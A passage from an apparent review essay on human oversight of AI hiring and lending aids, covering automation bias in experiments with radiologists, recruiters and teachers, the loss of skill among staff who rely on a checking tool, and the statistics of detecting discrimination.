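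Skill also has to be paid for. In the illustration staff lose 15% of it in each period unless the employer provides training or lets them do some of the work by hand, which is slower. The employer weighs these costs against the harm from missed errors. When the tool improves, the last hour of training prevents fewer errors than before and no longer justifies its cost, so the employer cuts it. The results after a long spell with a working tool are:

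| Checking tool | Share of possible hand practice kept | Human skill | Errors caught while the tool works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with illustrative settings, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. In the model, a better tool can leave staff much less able to manage without it, even though the employer foresees the decline in skill and bears the full loss from every missed error.

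Over a long history of working and interrupted periods, staff with the strong tool miss 8.8% of errors and staff with the weak one miss 15.0%, so the employer's choice is defensible on average. During interruptions, however, staff with the strong tool miss 41.3% and staff with the weak one miss 23.0%. An employer who wants to miss the fewest errors overall should choose the strong tool, but one who has promised to catch at least half of them at all times would also have to pay for more skill, which adds about 15% to the employer's costs in the illustration.

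Employers who bear only part of the harm let skill fall even further. With the medium tool, skill falls to 0.57 if the employer bears 30% of the harm, and staff catch only 23% of errors when the tool first fails, instead of 50%. Discrimination fits this case well, since much of the harm falls on the rejected applicant and the employer may pay nothing unless someone complains.

The result depends on skill and the tool being substitutes, so that a better tool makes extra skill less useful. In the model, this is always true if staff raise false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound cases. Below that rate, a better tool can make extra skill more useful while staff catch fewer than half of the errors. Even then, a better tool reduces spending on skill if untrained staff using it already catch at least half.

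### When nobody notices the failure

Gan and Gan's model covers failures that people recognise. When the tool stops, staff know they no longer have its help, and the employer starts to rebuild their skill at once, so detection in the office with the strong tool rises from 21.5% to 71.5% within ten periods. Staff can also become more suspicious. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage, with no more skill than before.

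A discriminatory aid, or a warning tool that misses discrimination, usually keeps running as normal, so staff have no reason to lower their threshold and the employer has no reason to pay for training. Staff may also keep trusting signals that have become worthless. Gan and Gan don't calculate this case, but we can extend their formula to it. If the strong tool's signals turn into random noise and staff give them the same weight as before, detection falls to about 7%, hardly better than flagging 5% of all cases at random.

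Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. A hiring aid can hide a fault without compensating for it, because one low score for a qualified woman looks like any other low score.

Gan and Gan suggest repeatedly testing the tool on new cases with known answers, so that a fall in its d′ reveals a silent failure. For discrimination, those answers depend on the chosen standard of fairness, and the test cases must include the relevant kind of discrimination. A tool that performs well on cases involving gender may still miss a postcode that reveals ethnic origin.

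### How easier checking leads to lost skill

If a good tool reduces the skill staff need on an ordinary day, the employer has less reason to maintain that skill. Gan and Gan model this through training and practice, but employers can also hire different people. Where less expert applicants can do the job, as happened with inventory clerks, an employer may hire them as experienced staff leave. The office then has less skill, although no individual has forgotten anything. Researchers who followed the same recruiters for years would miss this change.

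Decision support may also reduce the supply of future experts. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of programming. AI gives senior engineers more time for design by writing routine code, but junior engineers used to enter and learn the profession by writing that code. Junior recruiters may likewise have learned their job by sorting applications, the task a hiring aid takes over first. Autor and Thompson point out that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience at other firms. They expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar arrangements to fill the gap eventually, if trained workers are valuable enough.

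Gan and Gan show why it is risky for an employer to wait until a problem appears before retraining staff. In their example, staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, staff need about 1.37 times that level when the failure begins (1 ÷ 0.9³). If nobody notices the failure for a year, staff keep losing skill during that year too.

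Checkers need not lose skill when checking becomes easier. Employers may find cheap ways to keep staff in practice, and some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, a warning tool might show that a requirement for five years' unbroken service excludes far more women than men. Only someone who knows the job can judge whether the requirement is justified, so an employer would gain more from having such an expert as the tool got better at finding these patterns.

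## The case that no single checker can see enough

Some argue that even a skilled checker who judges one applicant at a time may never have the evidence to detect discrimination, because it is often a property of many decisions taken together. This third view differs from that of most defenders of domain expertise and most of their critics, who disagree about how much skill a checker has or needs but assume that enough skill would reveal discrimination in a single case.

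### What one recruiter can count

Suppose an aid recommends 40% of men and 30% of women for interview, although the men and women are equally qualified. A recruiter sees 50 of each, and the aid recommends 20 of the men and 15 of the women. That is a gap of ten percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance from one batch to the next, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.095

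or about 9.5 points, nearly as much as the gap itself. An aid that recommended 35% of each sex would still produce a gap of ten points or more, in one direction or the other, in about a third of such batches. And in about one batch in six, the discriminatory aid would recommend at least as many women as men.

A checker would have to see about 350 men and 350 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A recruiter who handles 100 applicants a month would need seven months and would have to keep count throughout. Seven recruiters at the same firm would see enough applicants in one month, but only someone who combined their figures would have that chance of detecting the gap.

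The gap is large by a common American standard. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain the four-fifths rule, which Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* describes as a rule of thumb: one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's if it is less than 80% of it. Here the ratio is 30 to 40, or 0.75. But the rule takes no account of chance, as these approximate figures show:

| Applicants of each sex | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the gap is statistically significant | Chance that women's rate is below four-fifths of men's | Same chance if the aid recommends 35% of each |
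|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5 points | 18% | 58% | 20% |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 32% | 62% | 12% |
| 350 | 3.6 points | 80% | 73% | 2% |

A recruiter who applied the rule to 50 men and 50 women would wrongly suspect an even-handed aid one time in five. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has warned that a selection procedure that satisfies the rule may still be unlawful, and courts often look at statistical significance instead.

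The EEOC may soon withdraw the rule itself. In October 2026 it submitted a final rule for White House review that would remove the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The civil rights statute behind the guidelines would not change, and an unexplained gap between groups can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, may matter more for auditors. It would end the federal duty to keep the records by race, sex and ethnicity that are needed to calculate the gap.

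Even a whole firm may have too few cases. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants and faces the same 40% to 30% disadvantage, an auditor needs about 170 minority applicants, and so about 8,400 applicants in all, to have the same chance of detecting it. Few employers see that many for one kind of job, but a software company that pooled results from all its customers might.

### When a single case is enough

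A checker doesn't need this arithmetic when the screen shows that a protected characteristic lowered the grade, as the specimen hiring screen did with a double minus beside the word "female". A single comparison can also be enough if two applicants differ only in a protected characteristic. A recruiter who can edit the gender entry can create such a pair by changing it and running the application again. If the aid always gives the same answer to the same inputs, a change in the grade shows that gender affected it.

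Real applicants rarely come in pairs who differ only in group membership. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) explains why individual cases are usually ambiguous. An observer often has no agreed standard of fair treatment and no comparable person from another group, and group membership tends to go along with other differences. A landlord who turns down a Muslim applicant for a flat may have done so because of the applicant's religion, or because another applicant documented better finances.

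Their experiments gave participants some of the information that a workplace lacks. Participants learned a rule that used three performance scores to determine which employees deserved a pay rise, then reviewed many decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those that might be biased. They were more likely to suspect discrimination when a decision matched common expectations about who suffers it, because they lowered their threshold for flagging it. The harm done by a decision also had a large effect on the threshold, but only a small effect on sensitivity.

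Even a clear rule about who deserves a rise doesn't settle whether a refusal was discriminatory. If a woman deserved a rise and the supervisors refused it, they treated her unjustly, but careless supervisors would sometimes do the same to men. Somebody has to compare the refusals given to women and men to find out whether her sex had anything to do with it.

Software can help by flagging cases for closer inspection. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that highlights possibly unfair outputs so that users know which ones to check for plausibility. The researchers hope that experienced users may learn to predict where the system will go wrong.

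Proxies defeat the test of changing the gender entry. Suppose that the aid has no such entry at all. It recommends 45% of applicants who have always worked full time and 20% of those who have worked part time, whatever their sex. One man in five has worked part time, and three women in five. The results are:

- men: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%
- women: 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

These are the same rates as before, and if part-time work has no bearing on the job, the women are still as well qualified as the men. But there is no gender entry to change, and a man and a woman with identical files get identical recommendations. A recruiter could compare any number of matched pairs and find nothing wrong. The disadvantage arises because more women than men have the kind of file that the aid marks down.

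A recruiter who knows that most part-time workers in a trade are women may suspect that the algorithm is using part-time work as a proxy for sex, but can't tell from one file how often a part-time record changes the recommendation or whether another variable offsets the effect.

### Green's argument against relying on checkers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, also concludes that governments should stop relying on checkers to catch an algorithm's faults, but he bases his argument on how people behave. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely. Green argues that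 most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they accept bad advice and override good advice.

Green thinks the policies therefore do harm, because officials who would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide can adopt it without misgivings once a person makes the final decision. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they count on frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

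Green's example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the software can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

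The policies also shift blame onto the people operating the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that the officers should have investigated properly, but that the people who chose to buy and use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

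The claim that people check badly is the part of this argument most open to revision. Green himself says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. He suggests, for example, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the research as mixed and cites tasks in which people decided more accurately when a machine narrowed their options to a set that probably included the right one.

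Better checkers would not resolve Green's objection about blame, because agency leaders could still blame the checkers when something went wrong. The statistical objection would also remain, because even a recruiter who judged every file perfectly would lack the other recruiters' figures.

### Checking the system instead of the case

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency needs permission to use an algorithm and must first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm may play the main role in decisions that need little discretion, while people should decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor. In cases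 between these, people should keep deciding without the algorithm unless tests show that it improves their decisions.

The tests must include the people who will use the algorithm. Green would begin with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then repeat them with practitioners. An accurate algorithm could still fail at this stage if staff used it badly. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep records of overrides and check them for racial disparities.

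Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed similar remedies after an experiment in which professionals followed a discriminatory decision aid as readily as a fair one. They distinguish systemic oversight, which ensures beforehand that the aid is fair, from individual oversight, which lets people override it. They want organisations to review overrides for bias and monitor the outcomes of the whole process, because a fair aid does not guarantee fair decisions.

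Suppose that testing has removed all bias from the aid, and it now recommends 40% of men and 40% of women. Recruiters reject 5% of the men it recommends and 25% of the women, and interview nobody else. The firm ends up interviewing 38% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.79. A test of the aid before use would show nothing wrong. A review of overrides would show the cause, and monitoring of final outcomes would show the gap even if nobody had recorded the overrides.

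Such monitoring could also help the individual checker. Professionals told the researchers that they seldom learned how their decisions turned out, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, suggests giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A recruiter with 50 men and 50 women on file should read such data cautiously, for the reasons already given.

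These proposals have less evidence behind them than Green demands for human oversight. The Joint Research Centre developed its ideas through interviews with 13 professionals and workshops with 14 researchers and 8 policymakers, but did not test whether those ideas reduce discrimination. Green supports his ideas mainly by argument and by analogy with existing procedures.

Dividing oversight has its own risks. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch the system over time and can have it retrained, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. When they applied this scheme to a hiring example with two designated overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Anyone who spots a problem in one layer also has to report it to the people who can act on it.

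### The applicant rejected today

One objection to this argument is that an audit comes too late for the person the aid has just rejected. By the time the aid has assessed 350 women in the first example, it has recommended 105 of them, 35 fewer than it would have at the men's rate. An audit can show that 35 women lost a recommendation, but not which of the 245 rejected women they were. Only a checker can stop a rejection before it takes effect, and when one look can settle a case of open discrimination, there is no reason to wait for more data.

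*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends combining forms of human oversight depending on the stakes. People "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance, others "on the loop" watch for exceptions, and people "in the loop" approve individual decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable groups.

Auditors also need domain experts. In the proxy example, an auditor who compares only applicants with the same part-time experience will find no gap between men and women, and may declare the aid fair, while one who ignores part-time experience will find a gap of ten points. The right comparison depends on whether part-time work matters for the job. It might for a surgeon, who needs constant practice, but it probably doesn't for a payroll clerk.

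Experts can also help auditors avoid false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated variables at the 5% level should expect about one to look suspicious by chance, even if the aid is fair. A recruiter who has noticed several good part-time applicants near the bottom of the list can suggest testing part-time status rather than all 20 variables.

Group figures can mislead readers. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, an experiment from 1994, gave participants the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an imaginary company. Participants easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less. They found unfair pay harder to detect when the better-qualified sex did not earn less, even though they had the figures.

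Hsee and Li (2022), in *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination*, found that judgements of discrimination also depend on whether people learn who was accepted or who was rejected. People expect equal numbers in the group they are shown and overlook what they could work out about the other. Suppose a firm accepts half of its 80 male applicants and half of its 20 female ones. The list of acceptances, with 40 men and 10 women, looks biased against women, while the list of rejections, with the same numbers, looks biased against men. Anyone reviewing outcomes also needs to know how many people from each group applied.

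Once an audit has identified a proxy, checkers can apply that finding to individual cases. If the firm learns that its aid wrongly marks down part-time experience, recruiters can ignore that part of the grade from then on. The firm can also reopen the files of rejected applicants who have worked part time, although by then it may have filled the posts.

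## Whether experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than novices

If domain expertise protects people from discriminatory recommendations, it should also help with the simpler problem of wrong advice. Researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced checkers most directly on this problem, because they can plant a wrong diagnosis or grade and count who accepts it without first choosing a standard of fairness. The results depend on the task. Experienced doctors reading medical images did better than beginners when the advice was wrong, though many still followed it. Among recruiters and teachers, the benefit of experience was small, inconsistent or absent.

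### Doctors reading images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

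| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread over half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

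Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have misread without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

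Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans. They rated the harmless spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For three fully qualified radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant, and for three specialists in brain imaging it stayed at 19. With the AI, the trainees also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, compared with 9 without it.

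The software also helped the trainees, who found every real aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. The specialists found at least 94% either way. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could skew the results. Kim and colleagues also chose scans with false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether specialists would spot an aneurysm that the software had missed.

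*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger group of 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students. Participants judged whether the eardrums in 21 photographs of children's ears were normal, had fluid behind them or were acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with invented AI predictions that were wrong for three of them.

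Hedman and colleagues measured automation bias with a ratio. It covers the cases in which a participant's first diagnosis was right and the AI then contradicted it:

automation-bias ratio = right diagnoses abandoned ÷ right diagnoses kept

Participants abandoned 174 right diagnoses and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that they gave up exactly half. The results for the three photographs with wrong predictions were:

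| Clinical experience | Automation-bias ratio | Right diagnoses abandoned | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 56% | 36% |

In the study by Hedman and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of the most experienced doctors by 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the students. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the advice did not mislead these doctors, because they take a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the doctors' ratio was 0.9. But a ratio of 0.9 means that the doctors gave up nearly half of their right diagnoses. The doctors were still 19 points more accurate than the students after the wrong advice, but they had led by 21 points before it, so most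 of what looks like resistance was an advantage they already had.

Experience affected which diagnoses people kept when the AI contradicted them. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience kept 53% of their right diagnoses and 40% of their wrong ones, while students kept 42% of their right diagnoses and 52% of their wrong ones. The experienced doctors were therefore better at judging when to follow the AI, which in signal detection terms suggests greater sensitivity and not just a different threshold. But the evidence on wrong advice comes from three photographs, which participants had found unusually hard even without the AI, and the most experienced group had only 34 doctors.

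### Recruiters and teachers

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants decided whether applicants were suitable to be head of quality management at a car company by comparing their CVs with a list of criteria. Half of the 16 CVs met the criteria. Some participants received advice, which was correct for three quarters of the CVs.

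In the first two experiments, 370 students and 242 HR employees did the same task with up to 45 seconds for each CV. The advice came either from a supposed AI system or from a supposed colleague, and these results combine the two:

| Participants | Accuracy without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| HR employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

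These figures give a d′ of about 0.8 for the students and 0.7 for the HR employees, so the employees were no better at telling wrong advice from right. The comparison was a weak test of experience, however, because the HR employees had worked in the field for only 3.1 years on average and half of the students had some HR experience too.

The other three experiments tested whether explanations help. In two of them, the AI system highlighted the words in the CV that had most influenced its advice. In the third, it showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The bars should have made some errors obvious, for example when every bar was green but the system rated the applicant unsuitable. Yet neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's decisions or helped them reject wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time. With the bars, participants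 who received wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than those who received no advice. All 791 participants in these three experiments were students, so the results don't show how experienced recruiters would respond to such explanations.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 French professionals involved in recruitment. Each read two CVs for an HR manager job, one of which fitted the job description much better. About 36% ranked the unsuitable applicant first when they had no recommendation, compared with 40% when a supposed human expert recommended that applicant and 55% when an algorithm did.

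The researchers expected recruiters with more expertise to trust the algorithm less, citing earlier work on other kinds of automation, including a study in which experienced drivers of farm vehicles were more reluctant to rely on collision alarms. They measured expertise by combining years in recruitment with the number of applications a recruiter usually screened, and found no relationship between expertise and trust in the algorithm's recommendation. But the recruiters' stated trust did not match their behaviour. They said they trusted the human expert more, yet they followed the algorithm more when both were wrong. The researchers did not test whether expertise was related to the choice of applicant, so experienced recruiters may still have followed wrong advice less often.

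*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, each reviewed one pupil's exercise. The exercise had five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh condition four answers were right, so the pupil deserved 8. In the lenient condition only one was right, so the pupil deserved 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, others that an AI system had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either condition.

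In the harsh condition, teachers were off by 1.4 points on average when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and by 1.6 when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient condition, teachers were off by 1.9 points on average with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

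The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teachers' years of teaching. In the harsh condition, the label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not on older teachers or those with less education or confidence. Monash Business School's article *AI blind spot* presents these group differences as one of the experiment's most striking findings. The paper itself describes them more cautiously because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. All the participants were teachers, so the experiment does not show how people who had never taught would have responded.

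### Who could judge the case without advice

These results are easier to reconcile given how well each group did without advice. The HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment were exactly as accurate as the students when working alone, so they had no better judgement for challenging the advice. The teachers had a list of marked answers, so anyone could work out the grade by counting. In the eardrum study, experienced doctors were better at the task without advice, and they kept most of that lead when the advice was wrong.

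In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, trainees and specialists were equally likely to rate the harmless spots as certainly clear when they worked without the AI. The AI's false alarms then changed the trainees' ratings but had little effect on the specialists'. This is the best sign in these studies that experience can make people less easily swayed by wrong advice, as well as better at the work. The trainees missed nearly a third of the real aneurysms when they read the scans alone, so they also had good reason to trust the software over their own judgment.

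Being able to see the right answer helps people resist wrong advice, but the advice still leads them to make more errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed 169 psychology students pictures of dark and light cells and told them that the more common colour indicated whether the patient had an invented disease. For ten of the pictures, the AI's advice was always wrong. Students with advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten, about three times the 0.69 misclassified by students without it, but they still got nearly eight in ten right. The inexperienced radiologists got two in ten right on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

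Individual skill may matter less than these group averages suggest. In the later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' radiology data, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited from AI. An employer who wants to rely on experienced recruiters could start by having them and some newcomers assess the same applications without recommendations. If the experienced recruiters do no better, the employer has little reason to expect them to catch mistakes in the recommendations.

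### Learning from results

A checker who can't recognise wrong advice beforehand might still learn that it was wrong from the outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with practising doctors, who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

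The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well for both groups: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, it did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. The doctors followed the labels in both:

| | Given the drug, "highly sensitive" | Given the drug, "less sensitive" | Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | Correct rating for both |
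|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In an earlier study by the same researchers, anonymous internet users behaved the same way, so medical training did not seem to help. However, the researchers did not test the two groups side by side, and they told only the doctors that the labels came from an AI. The disease and the drug were also invented, so the doctors could not use their medical knowledge. The experiments therefore show whether doctors learn from results better than other people do, but provide little evidence of how doctors would act with a disease they knew.

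Learning from these results was also harder than it sounds. In the first experiment a typical doctor gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones. Even though the drug worked equally well for both, the difference between the two recovery rates would have a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 27 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 17) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. A doctor who happened to see a difference of that size could reasonably have believed the label. But chance should favour each group about equally often, and the doctors on average thought that the drug worked better for the patients the AI had favoured. Bad luck with the figures cannot explain that.

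The doctors' choices also gave them less evidence to learn from. In the second experiment, they gave the useless drug to all but six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they had few chances to see that such patients recovered just as often without it. The problem is worse for recruiters, who never see how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters feedback on a more realistic task. He hired 181 of them to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The recruiters learned whether their first 12 decisions were correct, and the next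 32 counted towards the results.

On average, recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one. But those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and their decisions were somewhat more accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a measure that also took their confidence into account. Experienced recruiters were responsible for most of this effect. They did better than less experienced recruiters with the weakest AI, and worse with either of the others.

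Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters think for themselves more, which helps when the AI is often wrong and does harm when it is nearly always right. The veterans in Allen and Choudhury's IT experiment were similarly ready to reject advice, so in both cases the experienced workers may have had a lower threshold for overriding advice. The recruiting experiment can't show whether they were also better at identifying wrong recommendations, because it reports their accuracy across all applications together. It also relied on recruiters to rate their own experience, and 72% rated it high.

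### The cost of disagreeing

Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to show why a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking an application properly always reveals the right answer, but takes effort equivalent to C. The recruiter therefore checks only if the applicant's probability of being suitable, given the AI's recommendation, is between C and 1 − C, and otherwise accepts the recommendation.

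Suppose that half of the applicants are suitable and that C is 0.1. The model's formulas then give:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |

The better AI makes fewer mistakes, but more of them get through because the recruiter checks less. If checking takes three times as much effort, the recruiter makes fewer wrong decisions with the better AI (7.1%) than with the weaker one (9.0%). So an employer would have reason to prefer a weaker AI only if checking takes little effort and recruiters are good at it. The assumption that a check always finds the right answer is optimistic, given that the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment were right only 68% of the time on their own.

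Disagreeing with an AI can also create social or legal problems. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist who disagrees has to justify the disagreement. These radiologists could recognise a false alarm and still act on it. A senior specialist can probably defend a disagreement more easily than a trainee can, so some of the specialists' resistance may have come from their standing rather than their skill at reading scans.

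Dratsch thinks automation bias may decrease if people feel accountable for their own decisions, according to an article from the Radiological Society of North America. The effect probably depends on what they expect to be blamed for. The IT veterans feared blame for a faulty automated fix and rejected many good suggestions, while the radiologists worried about the consequences of ignoring a warning and felt pressure to accept bad suggestions.

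The grading experiment suggests that the direction of an error matters too, since the AI label made a difference only when the grade was too low. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took a harsh grade from an AI as a sign that it was competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and the paper also reports that they rated the human colleague as more able than the AI in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

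Whatever the reason, a tendency to let harsh errors stand would be a serious problem in hiring. An interviewer may discover that an aid was too generous to an applicant, but if the aid is too harsh and the recruiter goes along with it, the applicant is rejected and nobody at the firm is likely to notice the mistake. An employer who holds recruiters responsible only for bad hires gives them little reason to question a wrongful rejection.

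## How people respond to discriminatory hiring and lending recommendations

Recruiters who follow a wrong recommendation usually haven't noticed the error, but they may recognize that a recommendation is discriminatory and follow it anyway. Experiments that hide the decision aid's bias can't easily distinguish failing to notice discrimination from accepting it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that disclosed the bias.

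### An experiment that disclosed the bias

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of this experiment, which is the source of the specimen hiring screen. In the summer of 2023, each of the 1,411 professionals chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no aid, 474 had the "fair" aid, and 477 had the discriminatory aid, which favoured men and Germans and which the researchers call "generic". Most pairs differed in one protected characteristic, for example a man and a woman of the same nationality.

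The choices affected how much money participants earned, with 100 points worth €4.30. Recruiters earned 4 points for each sum their chosen applicant had added up correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, so in effect they had to guess how fast a stranger could add. Bankers lent 100 points, which the applicant turned into 300, and received whatever the applicant had decided to repay, so they had to guess how generous a stranger was. Applicants whom nobody chose got only a participation fee.

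Before the first pair, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Overall, 51% preferred men and 60% preferred Germans, although the professionals in each country tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The researchers then told users of the generic aid that it included the effect of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. A table showed that it gave high importance to gender and favored men. Users also answered a comprehension question about whether the aid discriminated. The screen displayed the bias too, so these professionals did not need recruitment experience or close attention to discover it.

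### Little influence from either aid

Even when the aid put one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that the fair aid would influence professionals more than the generic one, but it did not. The EU Policy Lab's summary leads with the equal influence of the two aids but omits how small that influence was.

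If people override a discriminatory aid and a fair one equally often, a d′ calculated from those overrides would be about zero. This d′ is only a rough measure of their sensitivity, because the fair aid would have made many of the same recommendations without using gender or nationality.

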